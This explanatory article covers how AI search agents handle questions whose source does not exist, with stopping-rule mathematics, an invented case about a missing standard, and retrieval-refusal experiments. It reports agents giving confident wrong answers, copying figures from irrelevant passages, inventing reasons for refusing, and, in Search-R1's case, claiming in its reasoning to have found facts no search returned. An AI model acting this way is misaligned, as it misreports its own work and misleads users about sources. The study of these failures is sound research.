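# How AI search agents behave when the source they need does not exist

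## Search agents, tool budgets and the ways a run can end

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by calling a search tool, reading the results and deciding whether to search again or answer. Examples include assistants that browse the web for a user and systems that companies attach to their own document collections. Searching lets the model answer questions about events after its training and cite documents. When no document answers the question, the agent has to infer this from a string of unhelpful results, stop, and report that it found nothing. A person using a search engine does this almost without noticing, but many agents keep searching or make up an answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use the term "over-searching" for continuing to search when further calls no longer improve the result.

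### One run, step by step

A run starts with a prompt that contains the question and a description of the tools. The model writes a query. A separate program, called the harness, passes the query to the search engine and adds the results to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation so far and writes either another query or a final answer. Each use of a tool, whether to run a query or open a page, is a tool call.

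Researchers often build search agents on ReAct, a format in which the model alternates a short written thought with one action. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents three actions: "search" fetches an article, "lookup" finds the next sentence in it that contains a keyword, and "finish" submits an answer. Such an agent keeps searching until it chooses "finish" or the harness stops it. For the open web, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one tool that returns titles, snippets and addresses and another that fetches the full text of a page, so following up a promising snippet takes an extra call.

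How an agent behaves after a failed search depends heavily on what the tool returns. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that the usual retrieval tool returns its best-ranked passages even when the collection holds nothing relevant, so a failed search looks just like a successful one. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, by contrast, returns an empty list when no page matches the query.

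When an agent runs out of tool calls, the harness can end the run immediately or give the model one last turn without tools. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a training method for agents that write research reports, does the latter. It allows at most 20 turns. If the agent reaches that limit or fills its context (the text a model can take in at once) without producing a valid report, tool use stops and the model writes the report from what it has collected. The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) forces an answer if the agent has not yet proposed one when the tool budget reaches zero or the remaining share of tokens falls below a threshold.

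A forced final turn ensures that the user gets a response, but its wording affects what the model answers. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to make no further tool calls and to give its final answer to the original question. They don't mention that "I could not find this" would be acceptable, so a model that follows the instruction literally will produce a value even if it hasn't found one.

### Limits on calls, tokens and money

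A search budget is the limit on what an agent may spend on one question, and developers set it in three different units.

The simplest budget is a cap on the number of tool calls. Anthropic's search tool has an optional cap on searches in a single turn. According to the documentation, simple factual queries take one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. Failed searches count against the cap, and if the model makes a direct search beyond it, it gets an error code instead of results. OpenAI offers a single cap across all its built-in tools, and its system ignores further calls to them. Liu and colleagues prefer counting calls to counting tokens. They argue that calls more directly determine how much outside information an agent can reach, and that it is hard to predict how many tokens a task with many steps will need.

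They also distinguish the budget from the cost. If *b*ᵢ is the number of calls the agent may make to tool *i*, and *c*ᵢ(*x*) is the number it makes on question *x*, then the budget requires *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every tool and every question. The cost is the price of the tokens the agent used plus the sum of *c*ᵢ(*x*) · *P*ᵢ over all tools, where *P*ᵢ is the price of one call. At Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, eight searches cost eight cents. Tokens are charged separately, and since search results count as input for as long as the agent keeps searching, irrelevant text keeps adding to the cost. Xie and colleagues express everything in tokens instead. They count a search call as 500 generated tokens and an input token as a quarter of a generated one, so eight searches count as 4,000 generated tokens, not including the results the model reads.

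A token limit can be a target or a hard stop. Anthropic's *Task budgets* are targets. The model gets a running countdown for the whole task and can pace itself, but it may overrun. A separate setting cuts a response off at a maximum length. Anthropic warns that if the countdown starts too low for the task, the model may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early. An early stop is therefore weak evidence that an agent has recognised that its search is hopeless, unless we also know what budget it was shown.

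Spending limits work in much the same way. In *Budgets*, a tutorial in Anthropic's collection of code examples, Avilla (2026) asked an agent for a brief on a software market and capped its token costs at ten cents. The agent made eleven tool calls, reached twelve cents (the system checks the cap only between requests to the model) and halted without having written anything to the user. Avilla then raised the cap to five dollars, and the agent picked up where it had stopped and delivered the brief for $1.83 in total. This question had plenty of sources. An agent that runs out of money while looking for a document that does not exist also stops without writing anything, so the user can't tell the two cases apart.

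The prompt may or may not mention the limit, whatever its unit. In Zhang and colleagues' basic set-up, the agent has eight actions, including "finish", but the prompt doesn't disclose this limit or that an unanswered question counts as wrong. A second version discloses both and adds a counter of remaining actions to every result. Liu and colleagues likewise insert a short notice of calls used and calls remaining after each tool response. Disclosure affects how much blame an agent deserves for continuing to search. Zhang and colleagues grant that an agent with no notice of a limit could reasonably keep searching, since one more query can seem to have no downside. They ran the second version to test this explanation.

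### An invented example: the missing Part 3

This case and the organisation in it are invented. A user asks, "What is the maximum formaldehyde emission that NSB 4417-3 permits for cork flooring?" The Northern Standards Board has published NSB 4417-1, on wood panels, and NSB 4417-2, on laminate flooring, which sets a limit of 0.10 milligrams per cubic metre of air. The board once planned a Part 3 on cork but never issued it. The user copied the number NSB 4417-3 from a supplier's brochure, where it was a mistake.

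The agent has eight searches, then one final turn without tools. Its search tool returns five passages for every query. Searching for "NSB 4417-3" brings up Part 2, along with a trade article about the whole series and some shop pages for cork tiles. Rewording the query brings up the same pages in a different order. None of the results includes a statement that Part 3 does not exist.

### Five reasons for finding nothing

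An unanswerable question is one that the available evidence cannot settle, and the evidence can fall short for quite different reasons.

| Reason | Example | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The document never existed | The limit in NSB 4417-3 | There may be no such standard; check where the number came from |
| The document exists, but the index lacks it | The same question, had the board issued Part 3 and sold it only through its own shop | This collection does not seem to hold it; ask the board |
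| Nobody knows the fact | Who won the 2030 football World Cup? | Nobody can know this yet |
| The question has a false premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | Tigers bear live young |
| The question is underspecified | What is the capital of Georgia? | Do you mean the country or the US state? |

The World Cup, tiger and Georgia questions come from Xie and colleagues, who built a test set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable in one of these three ways. A gap in the index is different because the question itself is valid. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) separates such "retrieval misses" from invalid questions in a study of 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. In one case, someone asked when the second season of a television series came out on DVD. The Wikipedia article paired with the question did not give the date, though it was available elsewhere on the web.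 Chandradevan and colleagues call this kind of gap an index hole, and they create holes by deleting the relevant passages from a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

The categories overlap, because a question about a limit in NSB 4417-3 also has a false premise, that NSB 4417-3 exists. An agent can usually refute the premise about tigers by finding a page on how tigers reproduce, but people rarely publish pages saying that a particular standard was never written. The agent has to rely on the standard's absence from the search results, which could also be due to a gap in the index. If the board had issued Part 3 and sold it only through its own shop, all eight searches could return the same passages.

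But the user needs to act differently in the two cases. If the standard never existed, the brochure is wrong and further searching is pointless. If it exists outside the index, the user should buy it. An agent that wrongly says the standard doesn't exist may lead the user to ignore a binding limit, and one that wrongly blames its search tool may lead the user to keep looking for a standard that doesn't exist. The probability that the standard doesn't exist after eight failed searches can be calculated, and it depends on how complete the index is. Unless the evidence is strong, an honest report mentions both possibilities.

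Earlier work on question answering offers a model for the wording. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), two annotators examined 100 unanswerable questions from a set of real search queries and traced 30 to an assumption that they could not verify from the associated document. The paper suggests a reply that names the assumption. For example, the system tells someone who wants to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel that it could not confirm that anyone sells them. This kind of reply suits Part 3 well because it tells the user which belief to check without claiming that the belief is false. *CREPE* (2022) argues that correcting a false premise answers the question. That is right about the tigers, but in Part 3 the agent would have to know that the board issued nothing.

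Some systems already vary their reply according to why they can't answer. One prompt in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tells the agent to ask for clarification when the question lacks information, point out false assumptions, and admit when it doesn't know enough. The system in *PassiveQA* (2026) distinguishes a topic that is absent from its knowledge base from one that is covered without the required detail. That distinction is useful to a user, but it doesn't show whether a document missing from the knowledge base exists elsewhere.

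### How a run can end

The best ending is a correct and grounded answer, meaning that a document retrieved in that run supports it. No such answer is possible for the cork limit, because the limit does not exist.

An agent can also answer correctly from memory, stating a fact the model learned in training with no retrieved support. If the board had issued Part 3, the model might have met the figure in training and could give it correctly even though the search tool failed. Scoring that only compares the answer with a reference cannot distinguish answers from memory from those based on retrieved passages. Chandradevan and colleagues can count answers from memory separately because they made sure that, on questions with an index hole, no passage shown to the agent contained the answer. They regard abstention as the desired result on those questions. Zhang and colleagues count a correct answer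 as a success wherever it came from, and some of their prompts explicitly permit answering from memory. An agent can therefore perform well by one standard and poorly by the other.

A wrong answer can look sourced. If the agent replies that the limit is 0.10 milligrams, it has copied a real number from a real document and could even link to Part 2, but that number isn't the limit for cork.

Abstention is a deliberate statement that the evidence found cannot settle the question. Xie and colleagues include replies that express uncertainty or offer partial information without committing to an answer, while Chandradevan and colleagues group hedged replies with wrong ones, so their abstention rates are not directly comparable. A refusal can also be dishonest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), which studies what agents tell users after a tool breaks down, separates an honest report from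 an "unfaithful refusal", and its annotators check the reason the agent gives. An agent that declined to give the cork limit because "the board withdrew Part 3 in 2015" would be abstaining, but it would also be inventing a fact.

The last type of ending is the empty answer, where a run ends with no usable final answer and no explicit abstention. Avilla's agent produced one when the money ran out. Formatting problems and time limits can also cause them. *ToolMATH* (2026), a test of tool use on mathematical problems, records "no answer" whenever a run ends without a final answer in the required form, and gives each question 120 seconds. An empty answer gives the user no false number, so it looks cautious in a table of error rates. But it would not tell the person asking about cork flooring that eight searches had found Parts 1 and 2 and no trace of Part 3.

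## What failed searches show about whether a source exists

Eight failed searches for NSB 4417-3 are evidence against the standard's existence only if those searches would probably have found it had it existed. Operations researchers have studied this problem in searches for lost objects since at least the 1950s, and much of their work also applies to search agents.

### How belief falls with each failure

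Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that a findable document exists, meaning one that the tool can return. Let *d* be the chance that a single search finds such a document if one exists. Assume for now that searches succeed or fail independently and that the agent recognises the document when it appears.

A run of *k* failures can then come about in two ways. Either a findable document exists and every search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*)ᵏ, or there is no findable document, which has probability 1 − *p* and makes failure certain. The belief that a findable document exists is the share of the total that comes from unlucky searching:

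belief after *k* failures = *p*(1 − *d*)ᵏ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ᵏ + 1 − *p*]

If *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.5, the agent's belief that there is a findable document falls to 0.54 after one failed search, then to 0.37, 0.23, 0.13 and 0.07 with each further failure. In odds, the agent starts at 7 to 3 in favour of a findable document, and each failure halves the 7 and leaves the 3 unchanged.

The answer depends heavily on *d*, which the agent rarely knows. If a single search has only a 20% chance of finding a source that exists, five failures leave the belief that it exists at 0.43 instead of 0.07. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes the same calculation applied to a map of the sea floor. Planners give each cell a probability, recompute the whole map after each unsuccessful stretch of searching, and use it to plan the next stretch. They often have to estimate subjectively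 how well their sensors would detect the object, because nobody has tested the sensors on it. A search agent has the same difficulty estimating *d* for an unfamiliar index.

An agent can set a stopping point without first estimating how likely the document is to exist. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) proposed gathering cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide, with the investigator choosing in advance how much risk of each wrong decision to accept. Under the assumptions above, the agent can't wrongly report a find, so its only possible mistake is giving up on a findable document, which happens with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. Keeping that risk at or below 5% takes five searches if *d* is 0.5 and fourteen if *d* is 0.2. This limits how many findable documents the agent misses over many questions, but the probability that a particular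 document exists still depends on *p*.

Real search results can also wrongly suggest that a source exists. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) studies a search of several locations for a target that may be missing, and it assumes that any observation can occur whether or not the target is there. A promising result therefore makes the target's presence more likely but doesn't prove it, and the procedure can still return "missing" as its answer. The figure of 0.10 milligrams in Part 2 is a similar observation, because it would turn up in a search for the cork limit whether or not the board had issued Part 3.

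### When another search costs more than it is worth

Write *b* for the agent's current belief that a findable document exists. The next search finds it with probability *b* · *d*. If finding it is worth *G* and a call costs *c*, another search is worth making as long as

*b* · *d* · *G* > *c*

With *G* = 1, *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5, the agent should search while its belief is above 0.1. After four failures, its belief is 0.13 and the expected gain from one more search is 0.064, slightly above *c*. After a fifth failure, the expected gain is 0.034, so the agent should stop. An agent allowed eight searches would leave three unused.

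The value of the answer has little effect on when the agent should stop. If the answer is worth five times as much and nothing else changes, the agent should stop after seven failures instead of five, because each failure halves the odds and a few more halvings cancel out a much larger gain. The difficulty of the search matters more. With *d* = 0.2, the agent should stop after nine failures, when it still sees a 24% chance that a findable document exists. With *d* = 0.05, even the first search isn't worth running, so the agent should stop before it starts, still 70% confident that a findable document exists. An agent can therefore be right to stop without having any grounds for saying that the document is absent.

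*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) adds a fallback reward to this rule, which matters for abstention. The searcher opens boxes and keeps the best reward she finds, or her fallback if that is better. If a box costs *c* to open and holds a reward *R* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, she should open it only when her fallback is worth less than *R* − *c*/*q*. For a search agent, *q* is *b* · *d*, and the fallback is the value to the user of an honest "I could not find it". If that value is zero, the rule is the same as the one above. If it is 0.3, the agent should stop after four failures. A scoring scheme that rewards lucky guesses also makes the agent stop sooner, but with a guess as its fallback.

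Under the simple assumptions, the agent could work out in advance how many searches to make, since nothing it sees short of the document itself changes the calculation. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, Ferguson's chapter on the mathematics of when to stop, gives a proofreading example with the same property. Each reading costs a fixed amount, each undetected misprint costs another, and each reading catches any remaining misprint with a known probability. Suppose the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, a reading catches half of those that remain, and a reading costs as much as one missed misprint. The proofreader can expect to catch 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.6 misprints in successive readings, and should stop after the third. Someone repeatedly searching a pile of files for relevant documents faces much the same calculation. But a reviewer who doesn't know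 how careful the reading is can learn something about that from what it turns up, while an agent looking for one document sees only failures until the search ends.

### Why looking one search ahead is enough

The rule compares the effort of one more search with the gain from that search alone. This might seem too narrow, since a search that isn't worth the effort on its own could still be worth making as the start of a longer series.

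If the next search has negative expected value, so does any plan to make up to *m* more searches, stopping early if one succeeds. The plan's expected value is a sum with one term for each search. Each term is the probability that the agent gets that far, multiplied by (*b* · *d* · *G* − *c*), with *b* as it would stand at that point. Belief falls with every failure, so if the expression is negative for the next search, it is negative for all the later ones too.

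Ferguson calls a problem "monotone", a notion he credits to Chow and Robbins (1961), if the one-step rule, once it calls for stopping, would still call for stopping at every later step, whatever the searcher observed. He proves that the one-step rule is optimal in any monotone problem with a limited number of steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, the proof needs a further condition, which is met when the gain is bounded and costs only accumulate.

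The rule does not always hold when there are several places to look. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross (1968) considers an object hidden in one of several boxes. He proves that the searcher should never stop while a search of some box has an expected reward above its cost. But stopping when no box meets that condition can be a mistake. In one of his examples, the object is in box 1 with probability 0.4 and in box 2 with probability 0.6. Each search costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. If the object is in the box searched, the search always finds it in box 1 but finds it only 65% of the time in box 2. Any single search loses at least 10 on average, and even the best pair of searches loses 1. Searching box 1 once and then box 2 up to twice gains about 2, because if the object is not in box 1 it must be in box 2, where each search has an expected reward of 65.

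If an agent is sure that a document exists and has two collections to search, failing to find it in one raises the chance that it is in the other. The effect is weaker for Part 3, because a failed search also raises the chance that the board never issued it. The one-step rule is safest for repeated searches of a single index.

### Reworded queries fail together

The assumption that searches fail independently fits search agents worst. The agent in the cork example rewords its query and gets the same pages in a different order. If the index held Part 3 only as a scanned image with no readable text, or under a title in another language, every English rewording would miss it for the same reason, so eight failed searches would be closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

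Suppose there is an even chance that the document is easy to find (*d* = 0.9) or hard to find (*d* = 0.1), and that rewording the query doesn't change which it is. The average *d* is still 0.5, so one failure still lowers belief from 0.7 to 0.54. But that failure also makes it likely that the document, if it exists, is hard to find, so later failures are less surprising. After five failures belief is 0.41, compared with 0.07 under independence.

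Weitzman notes that his model leaves out learning about correlated sources. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, address it for an object that may be absent and a sensor whose power the searcher doesn't know. Each failure lowers both the searcher's belief that the object is there and the estimate of the sensor's power. They prove that the product of the two never rises during the search, so a rule that looks only just ahead remains optimal. Applied to the easy-or-hard document, with the same costs as before, the rule has the agent stop after three failures, when its belief that the document exists is 0.46. Correlation between queries therefore gives the agent reason to stop sooner and to draw a weaker conclusion about whether the document exists.

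Tatsuno and Kisi also suggest a way to find out how good the sensor is. Before starting, the searcher scatters "dummies" in the area, false objects that give the same signal as the real one, and counts how often the sensor detects them. In one of their numerical examples the object is present half the time and the searcher wants to find it in 49.9% of all searches, almost the maximum possible. Dummies cut the expected search time from 13.3 units to 4.3. When the searcher aims to find it in only 23% of searches, they make hardly any difference. So the method pays off when the searcher wants to be nearly sure of not missing anything, which is also what someone needs before calling a document nonexistent. (The calculation leaves out the cost of putting a dummy back after each detection.)

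For a search agent, a dummy is a known document that resembles the missing one. The agent could describe the contents of NSB 4417-1 without giving its number and see whether the tool returns it. In the example, the agent already has some of this evidence because its searches keep returning Part 2, so the index holds at least one of the board's standards. The less the dummy resembles the missing document, the less this test shows. If the board gives Parts 1 and 2 away but sells Part 3, finding Part 2 shows little about whether the tool could reach Part 3.

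### "Not found here" and "does not exist"

So far *p* has been the probability that a findable document exists, but the user wants to know whether the document exists, even if the tool can't find it. Let *p* now be the probability that the document exists, and let *u* be the probability that this tool can't reach it if it does. Every search for an unreachable document fails, so if the document exists, the probability of *k* failed searches is *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*)ᵏ. This replaces (1 − *d*)ᵏ in the formula for belief.

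With *p* = 0.7, *d* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5, belief that the document exists is still about 0.55 after five failed searches. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

| Failed searches | Independent searches, index complete | Document either easy or hard to find | Half of existing documents out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
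| 3 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

In the last column, belief never drops below 0.54, however long the agent searches. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (Chew, 1973) includes an "unsearchable" location that may contain the object. Ross remarks that an object that may be absent is mathematically the same as one that may be in a box that every search overlooks. Searches are certain to fail in both cases, so repeated failures leave the odds between "exists but out of reach" and "never existed" at their initial 35 to 30.

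After five failures, the agent should assign a probability of about 2% to the document existing where this tool could still find it, 53% to it existing out of reach, and 45% to it not existing. The agent can reasonably report that it did not find the document in this collection and that more searching here is unlikely to help, but a report that the document does not exist would be wrong more often than right. The agent also had good reason to stop earlier, since under the cost rule three failures are enough when only half of existing documents are reachable. *DRNoise* (2026), a test of research agents in the presence of a misleading document, assumes in its theoretical analysis that every further query has at least some minimum chance of progress. That assumption fails when the document is unreachable.

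After eight failed searches, with the same *p* and *d* and treating the searches as independent, the probability that NSB 4417-3 was never issued is 99% if the index is complete, 81% if one existing document in ten is missing from it, and 46% if half are. The agent has to learn how complete the index is from something other than the failed searches.

### How people decide that something is absent

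Psychologists study a small version of this decision in visual search tasks, where people report whether a particular target is among the items on a display. In early experiments, each added item lengthened the search about twice as much when the target was absent as when it was present. Researchers took this as a sign that people check every item before answering "absent" but, on average, only half of them before finding a target. Later work cast doubt on that account. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes Chun and Wolfe's 1996 model as the most thorough model of "absent" responses. In that model, people inspect items one at a time, starting with those most like the target, and give up at a threshold they set from their experience of finding targets.

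A threshold of that kind works badly when some targets are much harder to find than others. *How did I miss that?*, a study that uses such tasks as a model for errors in reading medical scans, had people search for a mixture of specific objects, which they find quickly, and members of broader categories, which take longer. They tended to quit too early for the harder targets and missed a relatively high proportion of them. This is a mistake because any target still in the display after a quick look is probably a hard one, as in the easy-or-hard calculation above.

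People may also misjudge how hard a search is. In *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues (2023) asked participants to find a line at a particular slant among a grid of other lines, and made the task harder by varying the slants of the others. Participants did the task both with unlimited time and with displays lasting a fifth of a second. If they had been taking difficulty into account, those whose accuracy suffered most from the short displays should have searched longest before giving up when time was unlimited, but the study found no such relationship. This is a conference abstract about a simple laboratory task, so it is weak evidence about people in general, but it does suggest that we shouldn't assume even humans have a good sense of *d*.

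Yet people can recognise absence at once when they know that the target would have stood out. For example, they can tell immediately that a display of red and green items contains no orange one. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025) summarises the reasoning as "I would have found it". The judgement depends on a belief about one's own ability to find things, which is what *d* stands for in the formula.

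Librarians apply the same reasoning to documents, and they now have to do it more often. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports a growing number of requests for documents that chatbots made up. Staff at the Library of Virginia estimate that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions they receive by email, according to Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*.

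Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes how a librarian named Waite investigated the references in an article on mental health after bowel surgery. A colleague couldn't find two of them, which was suspicious because they were recent and the library usually finds recent references easily. Waite looked in the journal issues where the two should have appeared and found completely different articles. She then checked the full list and concluded that 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

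Looking in the journal issue is a different kind of test from running another search, because an issue has a complete table of contents and an article that appeared in it would almost certainly be listed. The Northern Standards Board's own catalogue could provide the same test for Part 3. Suppose the agent has failed eight times on an index that misses half of existing documents, and its belief that Part 3 exists is now 0.54. Suppose also that the catalogue would list a published standard 99% of the time. If Part 3 isn't in the catalogue, belief drops to about 0.01, lower than any number of further searches in that index could bring it.

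No table of contents covers every unique primary source, such as a letter or record that exists in a single copy. Some of the invented citations that reach the Library of Virginia are to sources of this kind. Sarah Falls, who leads researcher engagement there, told Scientific American that for her staff it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

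## Search tools that cannot report a miss

An agent using a ranked search tool has to work out from the returned text whether the search failed. This test is less clear than Waite's check of a journal's table of contents.

### Why a miss looks like a hit

A ranked search tool scores the passages in its index by how well they match the query. Older methods such as BM25 count the words that a passage shares with the query and give rare words more weight. Newer "dense" methods turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. The tool then returns the passages with the highest scores, often the top five or ten. Because it selects passages by rank, it nearly always returns some, even when nothing in the index is relevant.

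Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Semantics Delivery Network*, compare ranked search with fetching a page by its web address. A store of pages filed by address either holds the page or doesn't, so it can report a miss. A ranked search has no exact name to match, so its operator can only estimate whether better evidence exists outside the index. They propose treating a search as a miss when the estimated risk that looking elsewhere would change the top results exceeds a set threshold. They describe calibrating that estimate as an open problem.

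The estimate is hard because the score measures resemblance, and the best available document can closely resemble one that doesn't exist. In the cork question, a query about the formaldehyde limit in NSB 4417-3 shares almost all its words with Part 2, so Part 2 would score well.

Irrelevant results also create extra work for agents. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld records that agents needed before acting on a case, and in some runs added irrelevant ones. The irrelevant records led agents built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models to make about one more information call per case on average, but the study did not show that they made the agents less likely to act.

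### A search tool that can refuse

Chandradevan and colleagues tested what happens when the tool does report a miss. They took questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two articles. They ran each question once with an intact index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once with an index hole. To make the hole, they deleted the articles that supported the answer (about 30 passages per question) and any other passage containing an accepted answer.

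The experiment included a question only if the intact index returned a supporting passage in its top 20 results and none of the top 50 results contained the answer after the deletion. This and other filters left 257 of 2,837 Natural Questions and 783 of 5,918 HotpotQA questions. The experiment used 300 of the remaining HotpotQA questions. A scan of all 266,969 passages that agents saw in runs with the reduced index found no accepted answer.

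The agents could search up to eight times before a message instructed them to give their final answer. All except Search-R1, which kept its own prompt, were instructed to answer "unknown" if they could not answer the question. The normal tool returned five passages per search (three for Search-R1). In the refusal condition, every search on a question with a hole instead returned a null marker, followed by a statement that the tool had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. These refusals were always correct because the experimenters knew which questions had holes.

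The table shows the results on questions with holes. Each cell lists the figure for Natural Questions first, then the one for HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are open models from Alibaba, and Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's Claude models.

| Agent | Abstained, normal tool (%) | Abstained, refusal (%) | Wrong, normal tool (%) | Wrong, refusal (%) | Mean searches, normal tool | Mean searches, refusal |
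|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 / 12 | 91 / 97 | 79 / 84 | 7 / 2 | 1.2 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 / 41 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 55 | 0 / 0 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 16 / 41 | 34 / 80 | 51 / 49 | 37 / 15 | 4.1 / 6.4 | 4.1 / 6.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 35 / 48 | 35 / 45 | 2.2 / 4.1 | 4.3 / 5.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 / 2 | 3 / 5 | 53 / 50 | 46 / 47 | 2.3 / 3.3 | 2.3 / 3.1 |
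| Search-R1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 94 / 97 | 93 / 95 | 2.9 / 3.5 | 4.6 / 5.2 |

Across the two Qwen models and Haiku, the refusal raised the average abstention rate from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut the average rate of wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku did worse than these averages suggest, still answering wrongly on 37% of the Natural Questions after a refusal on every search. Abstention by a seventh agent, the older Sonnet 4.6, rose from 5% to 7% on Natural Questions and from 9% to 21% on HotpotQA.

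The scoring matches strings, so it can count a correct answer phrased in unexpected words as wrong. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore treat their wrong-answer rates as upper bounds, though they expect the differences between conditions to hold.

### Guessing after a single search

All of these agents averaged fewer than the eight searches available, and the two Qwen models hardly used the tool. With the normal tool, Qwen3-32B searched once per Natural Question, then gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. After one failed search, it can easily still be more likely than not that the document can be found, so the agent has no reason to stop looking or to guess. Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage, just as an agent looking for the cork limit might give Part 2's figure of 0.10 milligrams.

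Haiku searched far more, averaging 6.4 searches per HotpotQA question whether or not the tool refused. The refusals changed its final answers but did not make it stop searching earlier.

On HotpotQA, the refusal raised Qwen3-8B's mean number of searches from 1.4 to 4.1, although Chandradevan and colleagues say that it leaves the number unchanged for agents that comply. Some of the extra searching may be sensible, because a refusal gives an agent a reason to try other words, but here every further search was bound to fail.

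### Search-R1 and findings that no search returned

Search-R1 is a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. Its developers trained it to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched a reference, so it never received a reward for answering "unknown". When the tool refused, the model searched more before answering and abstained in under 1% of runs. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after refusals, it claimed in its written reasoning to have found something that it had never seen. For example, after four refusals in a row and no other results, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true in *Hamlet*, but the model hadn't found it by searching.

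The reward is a plausible reason for Search-R1's failure to abstain, but Search-R1 also wasn't instructed to answer "unknown", as the other agents were. Even when one of the refusal messages suggested "unknown" as an answer, Search-R1 abstained on only 5% of Natural Questions and 4% of HotpotQA questions. So the missing instruction can't explain much of the behaviour.

### When the model already has an answer

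When the tool refused, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4%. They answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and 43% wrongly. Most of the remaining runs produced no answer, as did about a quarter of Sonnet's runs overall.

Whether the correct answers count as failures depends on what the user asked for. A user who only wants the fact may be well served. On Natural Questions, Opus 5.5 got 46% right with every search refused, compared with 54% when the index was intact, so search added little to what it remembered. But a user who asked for a source gets nothing usable, even if the fact is right. Neither user can tell from a short, confident answer whether it belongs to the 39% or the 43%. The prompt required the final answer to be a few words on the last line, which left little room there for a reply that would serve both users better, such as "I couldn't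 find a source, but from memory I think it is X".

These questions are also easier to answer from memory, because Wikipedia covers their answers and large models learn much of Wikipedia in training. A model is much less likely to remember a limit from an obscure technical standard, and it cannot remember one from NSB 4417-3, which does not exist.

For these two models, the refusal worked less well than a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results did not support an answer. With the normal tool, the instruction raised their abstention rate to 17.3%. It raised the rate for the Qwen models and Haiku to only 32.3%, compared with 83.7% for the refusal.

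But the extra abstentions in Opus 5.5 mostly replaced correct answers. Averaged over the two sets of questions, it abstained about 20 points more often, while its correct answers from memory fell by 16 points and its wrong answers by only 4. In Sonnet 5.5, wrong answers fell by 6 points and correct ones by 3. The instruction improved both models if the goal is for every answer to have a source, but it probably made Opus worse at giving the user true answers.

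The filter that deleted leftover passages containing the answer removed passages in 27% to 36% of the Claude models' searches, compared with 18% to 24% of Qwen's. Chandradevan and colleagues explain that Claude often searches for a candidate answer it already has. This may be why the Claude models ignored the refusals, since an agent that uses search to confirm a remembered answer may treat a failed search as missing confirmation and keep the answer.

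### What the refusal should say

The experiment compared five responses to a miss. Averaged over the Qwen models and Haiku, they produced these abstention rates on questions with holes:

| What the tool returned | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|
| The usual passages, with no warning | 24.4 |
| The usual passages under a warning that they might be irrelevant | 29.2 |
| An empty list | 79.4 |
| A null marker alone | 79.5 |
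| The marker and an explanation | 83.7 |
| The marker, the explanation and a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5 |

The suggestion had the largest effect on Haiku, whose abstention rate on Natural Questions rose from 34% to 70%. It also cut Qwen3-8B's searches on HotpotQA from 4.1 to 1.7. Saying in the tool's description that the tool might refuse made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B.

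The warning gave much the same information as the refusals but failed. Unlike the refusals, it left the passages visible, and the agent tended to answer from them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different task, where agents had to count the records in a catalogue that matched certain conditions. The catalogue's interface sometimes returned a plausible but wrong count. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of those runs, and a warning that the count had failed a check lowered this only to 70.1%.

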